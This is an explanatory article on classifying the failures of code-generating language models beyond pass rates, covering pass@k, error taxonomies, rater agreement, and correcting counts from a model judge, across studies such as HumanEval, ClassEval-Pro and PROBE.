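# Error-category analysis in place of pass-fail scores in code-generation benchmarks

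## What a pass rate measures and what it leaves out

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems that produce text and code from a written prompt. Most benchmarks report one number per model, the pass rate, which is the share of tasks whose generated code passes every test. Error-category analysis records how far each failed attempt got, or what kind of mistake caused the failure, and compares models on the pattern of failures as well as on the pass rate.

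### From a task to a verdict

For each benchmark task, the model receives a description in English, sometimes with existing code, and returns code. Grading software runs that code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps faulty or malicious programs from doing damage, and checks it against tests that the model has not seen. The attempt passes only if every test gives the expected result, so failing one test out of fifty counts the same as failing all fifty.

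Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do. The benchmark uses an average of 7.7 tests per problem to check whether the model's function is correct.

Programming contests set self-contained algorithm problems with limits on running time and memory, and judging software returns a single verdict on each submission. *AutoCode* (2025) lists the usual verdicts as accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded and runtime error.

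Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects on GitHub. To resolve each one, a model must change the project's existing code so that previously failing tests pass and tests of the project's other functions still pass.

Tests replaced an older method that scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference answer. Similarity is a poor measure because a correct program can take many forms. When Chen and colleagues scored their own model's output with BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily. Running the code is a better check, and it resembles the way programmers accept one another's work. The practice spread with their benchmark, HumanEval, which had 5,845 citations by August 2025, according to *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025).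 But the results are only as reliable as the tests, and some tests are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken.

### One try or many: pass@k

Language models usually answer with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce working code on one occasion and broken code on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions to a task passes. The obvious procedure is to generate k solutions and see whether any of them works, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. They generated a larger number n instead (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones, and computed

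pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k solutions. The numerator counts the sets that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success.

If three of ten solutions are correct and k is 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five solutions, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them miss all three correct ones. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating it from the observed failure rate of 0.7 as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 0.83, but this method is biased and its estimates are too low on average. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

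The pass rate depends heavily on k, the number of solutions generated per problem. Codex-S, a 2021 OpenAI model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one solution per problem and 77.5% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone with the tests picks out the solution that passes, but a programmer looking at an autocomplete suggestion doesn't have those tests.

Reporting several values of k adds information about consistency. Two models can both score 50% at k = 1 when one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves each task on half of its tries. At k = 5, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores about 97%. But for any k, the calculation uses only the count of correct solutions and ignores what went wrong in the others.

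### Equal scores, different weaknesses

One argument against relying on the pass rate alone is that it counts different mistakes the same way. A program may lack an import statement (the line that makes a code library available), test for "greater than" where the task needs "greater than or equal to", or use a sound method that takes an hour to finish. Each counts as one failure. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science code, gives an idea of the usual mix. The pass rate across all the models it covers was 45.4%, which does not show that 32.9% of solutions gave a wrong answer, 20.4% stopped with a runtime error and 1.3% ran out of time.

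The next premise is that these mistakes need different fixes. An error message will usually identify the missing import, so a second attempt with the message added to the prompt may well correct it. The wrong comparison produces no message, so somebody has to find an input that exposes it. The slow program needs a different algorithm. If both premises hold, two models with the same pass rate can need quite different work, and the pass rate does not show this difference.

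An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Two models each attempt 100 tasks in a compiled language, where a compiler must translate the code before it can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 60 | 60 |
| Does not compile | 30 | 4 |
| Crashes while running | 5 | 6 |
| Runs but gives wrong output | 5 | 30 |

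Of Model A's 70 programs that compile, 60 pass (86%). Of Model B's 96, 60 pass (63%). If a repair tool fixed every compilation error, and the repaired programs passed as often as the model's other compiled programs, Model A would rise from 60 to about 86 tasks out of 100 and Model B from 60 to about 63. The estimate for Model A is probably too high. Grading stops at the compilation error, so it is unknown whether the program's logic was right, and the tasks on which Model A's code does not compile may also be harder.

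The premise about remedies is the easier one to dispute. Someone who runs generated code once, discards whatever fails and can easily spot failures loses nothing by choosing a model by pass rate. The argument is stronger for people who will act on the failures, such as a developer training the next version or a team building tools around the current one. It also matters to anyone worried about harm, because a wrong output may go unnoticed for months, whereas code that does not compile never runs.

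In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on finding vulnerable files, a task related to code generation that involves no code-writing. The model gets a general description of a type of security weakness and read-only access to a software project. It may issue up to 15 commands to search the project and must then name the files that contain the weakness. The 500 tasks come from real security fixes, and the correct answer for each is the set of source files that the fix changed. The score, File F1, combines precision (the share of named files that are right) with recall (the share of right files that the model named), and a perfect answer scores 1. The best system, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.229. Across all models, three runs per task produced about 38,500 imperfect trials.

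The researchers sorted every imperfect trial by fixed rules. A trial in which the model named no file counts as premature termination if the model issued at most three commands, as an inconclusive search if it issued 4 to 12, and as an exhausted budget if it issued 13 or more. If the model named files, the category depends on how many were right and how many were superfluous. Across all models, the most common outcomes were an exhausted budget (32.3% of imperfect trials) and wrong files (27.4%).

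Two models near the bottom of the ranking had similar scores but failed in different ways. CodeScout-14B averaged 0.044 and gave a perfect answer in 2.7% of trials, while MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 0.054 and was perfect in 2.4%. CodeScout-14B stopped partway through an inconclusive search in 52.0% of its trials, compared with 0.2% for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7 submitted wrong files in 59.5% of trials and exhausted its command budget in 28.0%, compared with 34.3% and 1.8% for CodeScout-14B.

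A model's failure profile is the distribution of its failures over stages or categories. The example is limited because the two models' scores agree mainly in that both nearly always fail. But the same pattern appears at the top of the table. GPT-5.5 and Antares-3B, a small model specialised for this task, gave perfect answers in 10.0% and 9.8% of trials, but GPT-5.5 exhausted its budget more than six times as often (15.6% against 2.4%).

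### What went wrong, and where it showed

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the rules in the vulnerability study. A log of commands can show that a model submitted the wrong files, but not whether it misunderstood the weakness or merely looked in an unpromising directory. The log records the symptom, which is what an observer sees when an attempt fails. For code, the symptom is a compiler message, an exception (an error that halts a running program) or a wrong output. The root cause is the mistake that produced the symptom, and correcting that mistake would remove the symptom.

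Working out a program's defect from the way it fails takes work. A program that crashes when it tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list may have a loop that runs one step too far, which a one-character change would fix. Or the loop may be correct, and the program may have misread the input format and built a list that is too short. The same loop error might also crash one program and silently add a stray number to a total in another. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, encountered both problems in a study of twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. They judged that test results could not identify the underlying defect, and inspected failing programs by hand. Programs that failed different sets of tests often shared a root cause.

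Researchers can also label a failure by its stage or by its error category. The failure stage is the first step that an attempt does not complete in a fixed sequence, such as compile, run, and give the right output. An error category is a named kind of mistake, such as a missing import or a wrong condition, and a set of categories with written definitions is a taxonomy. Grading software can record the stage, but someone usually has to read the code to assign a category or, for a coding agent that works over many steps, read the trajectory, which is the record of everything the agent did.

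The same category of mistake can appear at different stages in different languages. An undeclared variable stops a program from compiling in a compiled language such as Rust, but it can cause a runtime error in an interpreted language such as Python, which has no separate compilation step of this kind. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) left interpreted languages out of *Unreliable in Practice?* partly for this reason. A comparison of failure stages across languages can therefore reflect differences between the languages as much as differences between the models.

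Recording each stage of an evaluation can rule out an explanation for why one model scores lower than another. In SWE-bench, a proposed change must first apply, meaning that it fits the files it is supposed to edit, before any test can run. Jimenez and colleagues reported how often changes applied as well as how often they resolved the issue. SWE-Llama 13b, a model that they had trained for the task, produced changes that applied in 53.6% of cases and resolved 0.7% of the issues. For Anthropic's Claude 2, the figures were 43.1% and 2.0%. Much better models have long since replaced both, but the comparison shows that badly formed changes cannot be why SWE-Llama trailed Claude 2, because its changes applied more often.

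Recording a stage also requires a rule for programs that fail in more than one way. A program might give a wrong output on its first test and crash on its third. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) follows contest practice and reports the first failure, so it would record a wrong answer. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) ranks the verdicts by severity and keeps the worst, which would be a runtime error. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, avoid choosing a single verdict by dividing each solution among six outcomes in proportion to its test results. A program that passes one of three tests and crashes on the other two counts as one-third passed and two-thirds error.

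Engineers were sorting software defects into categories long before AI wrote code. Orthogonal defect classification is an established taxonomy they use to categorise faults in human-written software and guide diagnosis. *Unreliable in Practice?* considers it for generated code but rejects it because its categories are coarse and none is specific to compilation errors. That omission makes sense for human programmers, whose editors and compilers normally catch such errors before anyone else sees the code, but a model without those tools leaves them in the code it submits.

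### Shares, rates and partial credit

An error category's rate is its percentage of all attempts, and its share is its percentage of the failures. In *DSEffi-Bench*, runtime errors had a rate of 20.4%. Since 54.6% of solutions failed, their share was about 37%. The rate equals the share multiplied by the overall failure rate, so the gap between the two widens as models improve.

Confusing an error type's share of failures with its rate across all tasks can reverse a comparison. Suppose a strong model fails 10 tasks in 100, five of them at compilation, while a weak model fails 60, twelve of them at compilation. Compilation errors are half of the strong model's failures and only a fifth of the weak model's, yet the weak model makes more than twice as many. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), which evaluated openly available code models in several programming languages, found that compilation errors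 were the leading type of failure for every model. They tended to be a smaller share of failures for stronger models, which had relatively more runtime errors or wrong answers. Stronger models may still give fewer wrong answers overall, because they fail fewer tasks.

The vulnerability study reports its pooled results as shares of imperfect trials, but its results for single models as rates over all trials, including successes. GPT-5.5 submitted wrong files in 46.4% of all its trials, or about 52% of its failures.

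Some benchmarks give partial credit by reporting the fraction of tests that each attempt passes, which recovers differences that a strict pass rate loses. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch, found that the median run passed 32% of tests, with a cluster of very low scores and the rest spread fairly evenly. Counting only perfect runs would have hidden most of that variation.

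Partial credit, the fraction of tests a program passes, does not show why the program fails the rest. Two programs that each pass eight tests out of ten may fail the other two for unrelated reasons. The fraction also doesn't reliably measure how close a program is to being right. A program with a missing import can fail every test and need only one line to fix it. A function that always answers "yes" will pass half the tests of an evenly balanced yes-or-no problem, even though it contains no logic for solving it. Chen and colleagues declined to use partial credit on APPS, a large set of contest-style problems, noting that the benchmark's creators had reported it only to get steadier numbers while the strict scores were very low.

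The usefulness of the fraction of tests passed also varies with the benchmark. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, the fractions clustered near zero and one, so they did little to separate nearly correct programs from badly wrong ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) used the fraction as a training signal, rewarding models for each test passed instead of only for complete success, and found no reliable improvement. Although that experiment concerns training rather than evaluation, it gives some reason to doubt that a program that passes more tests is always closer to correct.

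### Whether two raters agree

Error categories depend on judgement, and two careful people can read the same faulty program differently. Researchers therefore often have two raters label the same failures independently and then measure how well the labels match. The plain percentage of matches is a poor guide, because raters who both favour a common label will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance, then

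kappa = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose two raters label 100 failures. Each gives label A to 80 of them and label B to 20, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The raters achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

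In this example, agreement was weaker on the less common label, B. The figures imply that the raters both chose A for 72 failures, both chose B for 12, and split on the remaining 16. When one rater chose B, the other agreed only 60% of the time, well below the overall agreement of 84%. Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. If both raters had used A and B equally often, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

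Kappa measures how consistently raters agree, not whether their labels are correct. Two people trained on the same written definitions can misread them in the same way, and so can a person and a language model used as a judge.

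## Labelling errors by hand, from HumanEval to whole classes

In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) labelled by hand the root causes of errors in 557 incorrect solutions that six models wrote for HumanEval. They posted the study in June 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the results are out of date, but the researchers' method of deriving error categories is still in use.

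The 557 solutions include 19 that passed every test but turned out on inspection to be wrong. One, by GPT-3.5, converts a number to another base but returns an empty string for zero, a case that HumanEval's tests don't cover.

### Building the categories

Wang and colleagues used open coding and thematic analysis, two social science techniques for material without ready-made categories. In open coding, researchers read a sample and give each thing they find a short name. In thematic analysis, they group the names into broader themes. They merge names that mean the same thing, split any that cover two different mistakes, and define each remaining category. Several people then apply the definitions independently. Where their labels differ, they discuss the case and either correct a label or change the definitions.

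Two of the researchers started with 160 randomly chosen solutions. Working separately, they ran the failed tests, stepped through each program to find the faulty part, and noted the cause. They followed the approach the model had taken, because a difference from HumanEval's reference solution is not necessarily the mistake. After discussing their notes with the rest of the team, they had seven labels for what was wrong and eight for where it was.

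Two colleagues then joined them, and all four labelled the same ten solutions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was only 0.37 on what was wrong and 0.32 on where the mistake was, because the list had no categories for some of the mistakes. After they added categories, agreement on ten more solutions rose to 0.68 and 0.69. A third batch of ten contained no new kinds of mistake, and agreement was 0.84 and 0.71. Ten solutions are too few for a precise kappa, so these figures are rough.

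By then the team had 13 categories for what was wrong and 14 for where the error was. The first two researchers labelled the remaining solutions, agreeing with a kappa of 0.91 on both, and the whole group settled the disagreements (29 on what was wrong and 28 on where). The labelling took about 328 hours of work, or 35 minutes per solution.

### One mistake, two labels

The study calls its two dimensions semantic and syntactic characteristics. The semantic label describes what is wrong with the code's meaning, and the syntactic label gives the part of the program that contains the mistake. The term "syntactic" is slightly confusing because it doesn't refer to syntax errors, which prevent a Python program from running, and most of the incorrect solutions did run.

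HumanEval's Task 151 asks for the sum of the squares of the odd numbers in a list, ignoring negative numbers and fractions. CodeGen-16B, a 2022 model from the software company Salesforce, wrote this (variables renamed):

```python
def double_the_difference(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0 and n % 2 != 0:
            total += n ** 2
    return total
```

The function checks that each number is positive and that dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder. For 2.5 the remainder is 0.5, so the function treats 2.5 as odd. Given the list [3, 2.5], it returns 15.25 instead of 9. The semantic label is "missing condition", because nothing excludes fractions. The syntactic label is "if error", because the missing check belongs in the if statement.

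### What six early models got wrong

The revised paper reports that the models made mistakes in similar places but for different reasons, even on the same task, though its conclusion describes the distributions of both locations and reasons as different. For five of the six models, the two most common error locations were whole blocks of code that were wrong or missing. The table shows the most common semantic labels, as ranked on the study's data site, *LLM Code Error*.

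| Model | Pass rate | Incorrect solutions | Most common mistake | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1.3B | 12.2% | 144 | Wrong direction | Missing multiple steps |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 139 | Wrong direction | Missing multiple steps |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 110 | Missing multiple steps | Incorrect condition |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 104 | Meaningless code | Missing multiple steps |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.2% | 42 | Wrong direction | Incorrect condition |
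| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 18 | Wrong direction | Incorrect condition |

"Wrong direction" means the code follows a mistaken idea of the task. In a problem about emptying wells with buckets, GPT-3.5 pooled the water from all the wells, although each well had its own bucket. "Meaningless code" is valid Python that does nothing to solve the task, such as a function containing only a placeholder.

CodeGen-16B's main errors were missing multiple steps (17.1% of the total), incorrect condition (14.7%), meaningless code (14.0%) and wrong direction (10.9%). One solution can contain several errors. The two strongest models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, seldom left out steps.

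An earlier version of *Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?* estimated repair effort by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each incorrect solution into a correct one. About 85% needed more than 50 edits, and 26% more than 200. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed less often, but their failures typically needed more edits. These counts probably overstate the work, because they measure the distance to HumanEval's reference solution, except for 17 solutions that took a different approach. In Task 151, for example, CodeGen-16B's solution lacks only one condition, but the count also includes harmless differences in variable names.

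The same version used the length of the task description as a rough measure of complexity. All six models did worse on longer descriptions, and none solved a task described in more than 180 words. But an easy task can have a long description. The description of Task 78 is 165 words long, though the task is only to count certain digits. The reference solution does this in one line, while CodeGen-16B's function just returned zero.

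About 56% of the incorrect solutions passed some of the tests. Mistakes in an if statement usually left the rest of the program working, and 84% of these mistakes occurred in solutions that failed only some tests. Meaningless code more often failed every test. A solution could also pass tests by luck, which partial credit would reward. In a task to recognise products of three primes, InCoder-1.3B's solution checked whether the number was below 100 and divisible by 3, which gave the right answer for 5, 10 and 30.

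The revised paper adds a small trial of whether the labels help with repair. GPT-4 fixed 4 of its 18 HumanEval failures without the labels and 7 with them. On 84 failures from BigCodeBench-Hard, a harder benchmark whose tasks draw on many code libraries, it fixed 3 without the labels and 12 with them. However, the labels came from people who had already found each mistake, so the prompts contained part of the answer.

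### Other taxonomies and harder tasks

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorted 5,072 errors made by seven models into its own categories of syntax, runtime and functional errors (code that runs but does the wrong thing), with 12 subtypes. Functional errors were the most common in almost every case, but on contest-style problems StarCoder-2 had runtime errors in 43.3% of tasks and functional errors in 37.3%, mostly because its functions did not accept the specified input.

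Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, traced 12,837 HumanEval errors by 14 models to 19 causes. Simple rules could fix three of these: missing imports, inconsistent indentation, and "function overflow", where a model keeps writing extra functions until it reaches its length limit, leaving the last one unfinished.

By late 2025, the best models made too few mistakes on HumanEval to build an error taxonomy from. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (November 2025) tested six models on four benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, but 109 of the 148 in BigCodeBench-Hard.

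The researchers then examined the 114 tasks that all six models had failed. They recorded a flawed or incomplete algorithm most often (67 times), followed by treating the task as a more familiar one (45), formatting mistakes (42) and mishandled edge cases (29). Some tasks showed more than one pattern. The only HumanEval task among them asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, and all six models treated it as the standard problem of checking that brackets balance. Because the study covers only tasks that every model failed, it identifies failures the models have in common and can't be used to distinguish between them.

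Some of the failures may not be weaknesses. Llama-3.3-70B failed the most HumanEval tasks of any model but the fewest BigCodeBench-Hard tasks (101). One BigCodeBench-Hard task asks for code that goes through the addresses in a computer network. Llama's code went through all of them, as the prompt literally asked. Claude Sonnet 4's code followed the usual Python convention of skipping two special addresses and failed the tests.

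### Whole classes

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) objected that studies of standalone functions miss the mistakes that occur in production code, which depends on surrounding code. A class, which bundles data with the functions that use it (called methods), is a step closer to production code.

*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 Python classes with about nine methods each. The classes draw on code posted to GitHub since January 2025, to make it less likely that models had seen the answers in training. The model receives an outline of the class and has to write the working code. Of the five models tested, Qwen3-480B had the highest pass rate when writing each class in one go, at 45.6%, and GPT-5.1 had the lowest, at 27.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-30B scored in between.

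Three annotators, each with more than three years of Python experience, labelled a sample of 500 failed classes. They read the prompts, the code and the error messages, and could give a failure several labels. Each failure counts once in the totals, under its most direct root cause. Fleiss' kappa for agreement on the main categories was above 0.7.

| Category | What it covers | Share of the 500 failures |
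|---|---|---|
| Logic | Code that runs but does the wrong thing | 56.2% |
| Dependency | Code that breaks a link to the data, methods or libraries it needs | 38.0% |
| Integration | Methods that look right individually but do not work together | 2.6% |
| Syntax | Invalid code or unresolved names | 0.6% |
| Other | Mainly behaviour that nobody asked for | 2.6% |

In one logic error, a function that should have rejected users who were missing or offline checked only whether they were missing. In a typical dependency error, the class stored a session's identifier under one name and tried to read it under a slightly different one.

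The annotators sampled only classes in which at least one method worked. A true syntax error stops Python from loading the file, so every method fails and the class can't be sampled. The 0.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often these models write invalid code.

Chen, Xie and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is coordination between methods. They point out that 84.2% of Qwen3-480B's methods were correct, but only 45.6% of its classes. That gap is weak evidence, because it would appear even if methods failed independently. If nine methods each had an independent 84.2% chance of being right, all nine would be right only 21% of the time. The dependency errors are better evidence, but logic errors were more common, and some, like the forgotten offline users, occur within a single method.

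The 500 failures include 100 from each of five generation strategies. When models wrote the whole class at once, 50% of the sampled failures were logic errors and 44% were dependency errors. Writing the methods one by one, in the order listed, raised the share of dependency errors to 53%.

Two other strategies order the methods by how they depend on one another. Bottom-up generation starts with the methods that rely least on others, and top-down generation starts with the highest-level ones. Logic errors made up 67% of failures for bottom-up and 63% for top-down, and the study's totals imply that dependency errors averaged 28% across the two. Top-down generation had the largest share of integration errors, at 9%. In the last strategy, compositional generation, the model writes each part without seeing the others, and the parts are then joined. Logic errors made up 59% of its failures and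 dependency errors made up 37%.

The sample for each strategy came from whichever model did best with it, so a difference between strategies could be a difference between models. Some strategies, however, share a best model. Judging by the pass rates, Qwen3-480B was best both at writing the class at once and at bottom-up generation. Its logic errors rose from 50% of failures with the first strategy to 67% with the second, while its pass rate barely changed (45.6% and 46.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at both method-by-method and top-down generation, and its dependency errors fell from 53% to at most 28%. The order of writing therefore seems to change the kind of mistake. Smaller differences may be chance, since a share measured on 100 failures has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

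Sampling the best model also leaves out the most striking result, the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate from 44.7% when it wrote the class at once to 1.3% with the compositional strategy. The annotators labelled compositional failures only from Kimi-K2, which performed best with that strategy.

### What the method does to the result

The way annotators group errors can change which mistake ranks first. Among the 13 semantic categories Wang and colleagues use, CodeGen-16B's most common mistake on HumanEval was missing multiple steps. When they group those categories under seven headings, "garbage code" leads with 28% of errors, ahead of missing one or more steps with 22%. Garbage code covers meaningless code, comments with no code, and wrong direction. Wrong direction fits poorly there, because code based on a misreading of the task may still be a serious attempt at it. Moving it to another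 heading would cut garbage code to 17% and put missing steps first.

Categories from different studies are also hard to compare. A missing import is a syntax error for Dou and colleagues and a dependency error in *ClassEval-Pro*. Wen and colleagues give it its own category, and Wang and colleagues list "import error" as an error location. Even within a single taxonomy, some failures fit more than one category. Another team might have defined the categories differently, even where kappa is high.

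All of these studies used Python. With a compiled language, the compiler would catch some errors first, which would change what is left to label. A Java compiler, for example, would have rejected the class that mixed up the names of its session identifier, so a developer could have caught that mistake without writing any tests.

Small samples are a particular problem for the best models, which produce few failures to study. GPT-4's profile on HumanEval is based on 18 solutions. If six of them had the same label, its share would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 56%. A harder benchmark produces more failures, but it also changes the tasks, so GPT-4's profile on HumanEval is not comparable with a newer model's on ClassEval-Pro. Labelling 10,000 failures by hand, at 35 minutes each, would take nearly 6,000 hours, which is one reason to use a language model instead.

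## Classifying 86,726 compiler and runtime errors with a language model

In *Unreliable in Practice?* (August 2026), Nogueira and colleagues used a language model, called a model judge, to categorize the failures of 86,726 programs that crashed or did not compile. Model judges make mistakes, so the researchers first had to measure how often theirs was right.

### Which failures the study counts

The programs are attempts at the 1,651 contest problems in PROBE, the team's own benchmark. Seven models each wrote five solutions per problem in each of four compiled languages: C++, Java, C and Rust. Four are small models: Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion and 14 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16 billion). GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are cheaper commercial models, and GPT-oss-120b is a larger model that anyone can download. All seven date from 2024 or 2025 and are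 far behind the best models of late 2026.

The models also had no compiler. They wrote each program in a single pass, and if it failed, they received an error message and up to two more attempts. The results therefore describe first drafts, not the code a coding agent would submit after compiling and testing it.

Of the 86,726 programs, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed on at least one test. Rust, which has the strictest compiler of the four languages, accounts for 23,416 of the compilation failures, and Java for 6,996.

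The researchers left out programs that gave a wrong output or ran out of time, because neither failure comes with a message about its cause. One PROBE problem asks whether √a + √b is less than √c. A model's program computed the square roots and compared them, which works unless the two sides are so close that rounding changes the answer. The output doesn't show that rounding was the cause, so the labeller has to infer it from the task and the code. For PROBE, Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 30 failures of each type by hand and found fewer shared causes among wrong outputs than among the other types.

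This choice excludes most of the stronger models' failures. In C++, GPT-4.1-mini failed 32% of PROBE's test runs, if a program that doesn't compile counts as failing every test. Wrong outputs and timeouts made up 28 of those 32 percentage points, so the study covers about an eighth of the model's failures. It covers nearly three-quarters of Qwen2.5 14B's failures in Rust, where compilation errors and crashes made up 55 of 76 points.

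### Building the classifier

The researchers adapted their taxonomy from *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which labelled 728 ChatGPT solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site. They removed LeetCode-specific categories, merged overlapping ones, and added missing imports, an "other" category and several errors specific to Java or Rust. The final taxonomy has 15 categories for compilation errors and 16 for crashes.

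Two experts then labelled 300 randomly chosen compilation failures and 300 crashes, 75 per language in each case. They worked independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. A program can contain several compilation errors, so each expert could give it a set of labels. The researchers measured agreement on these sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the two sets share by the number of different labels in either:

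J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one expert chooses "missing import" and "undeclared variable" and the other chooses only "missing import", they share one label out of two, and the index is 0.5. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no labels in common score 0. The experts scored about 0.8.

Each crash received exactly one label, so the researchers could measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which was about 0.62. This figure is not directly comparable to the Jaccard index, which does not correct for chance agreement. Still, a kappa of 0.62 means that the experts often labeled the same crash differently before they discussed it.

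The team tried GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges, giving each the code, the error message and a summary of the test results, but no worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' full set of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was clearly better, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference or lowered its accuracy, so the researchers used it with a plain prompt.

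| Exact-match accuracy | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, compilation errors | 91% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, crashes | 81% | 91% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, compilation errors | 80% | 88% | 59% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, crashes | 71% | 80% | 53% | 72% |

GPT-4.1-mini is also one of the seven models studied, so it labelled its own errors as well as those of the other six. The researchers did not report its labelling accuracy separately for each model's code.

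Nogueira and colleagues take the very small number of errors classified as "other" as a sign that the taxonomy covers nearly everything, but the hand-labelled sample gives some reason for doubt. The experts put 13 of its 75 Java compilation failures (17%) in "other", and the classifier put only nine of those 13 there. In the full results for the plain prompt, the classifier put 3.6% of Java compilation errors in "other".

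### Correcting the counts

The classifier's most common mistake with crashes was labeling too many of them "out of bounds", which means the program tried to read or write past the end of a list or other data structure. Many C and C++ crashes produce only the message "segmentation fault", which means the program accessed memory it wasn't allowed to use. Running out of memory or a function calling itself too many times can produce the same message. With so little information, the classifier tended to label these crashes "out of bounds".

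The researchers corrected for this with the classifier's precision and recall on the hand-labelled sample:

corrected count = count × precision / recall

Multiplying a label's count by the classifier's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the cases it missed. In the C++ sample, the experts found 33 out-of-bounds crashes. The classifier used that label 41 times and was right 32 times, giving a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.97. So 100 such labels correspond to about 100 × 0.78 / 0.97 = 80 true cases. Applied to the plain-prompt results, the correction lowers the out-of-bounds share of C++ crashes from 60% to about 48%, but out-of-bounds remains the largest category.

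Nogueira and colleagues report that correcting the counts changed none of their overall trends, but they omit the corrected figures for lack of space. Their precision and recall figures suggest that correction would reverse the order of at least one pair of categories. In Rust, the classifier counted 1,603 out-of-bounds crashes and 1,264 caused by misreading the input. Its precision and recall were 0.64 and 1 for out-of-bounds crashes, and 0.95 and 0.68 for input errors. Correcting for these gives about 1,030 out-of-bounds crashes and 1,770 input errors. The hand-labelled Rust crashes also include more input errors (28) than out-of-bounds errors (14). A likely explanation is that misread input often causes an out-of-bounds crash, and the classifier labelled the symptom instead of the root cause.

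Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the problem more generally. They consider a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, which here would mean deciding whether a failure belongs to a category. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of failures outside the category that the judge correctly leaves out. If the category's true share is θ, the judge will on average report

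p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A category that makes up 10% of failures will then appear to make up 36%, because the judge wrongly adds 30% of the other failures to it. Rare categories come out too large and very common ones too small. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

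For C++ crashes, the hand-labelled sample implies a specificity of 0.79 for "out of bounds". The formula then gives a corrected share of 51%, close to the 48% from the other method.

The two methods differ more when the hand-labelled sample has a different mix of errors from the full collection. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends directly on that mix, because false alarms make up more of the judge's labels when true cases are rare. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both sets, their estimate stays unbiased when the mix changes, while several common alternatives do not. That condition can fail. Segmentation faults are common in C and rare in Rust, so specificity measured on one language should not be used for the other.

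Any correction is also uncertain because the samples are small. The C++ precision of 0.78 is based on 41 labels and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.88. The 100 labels could therefore correspond to about 65 to 91 true cases, even if the recall is exactly right.

### Compilation errors

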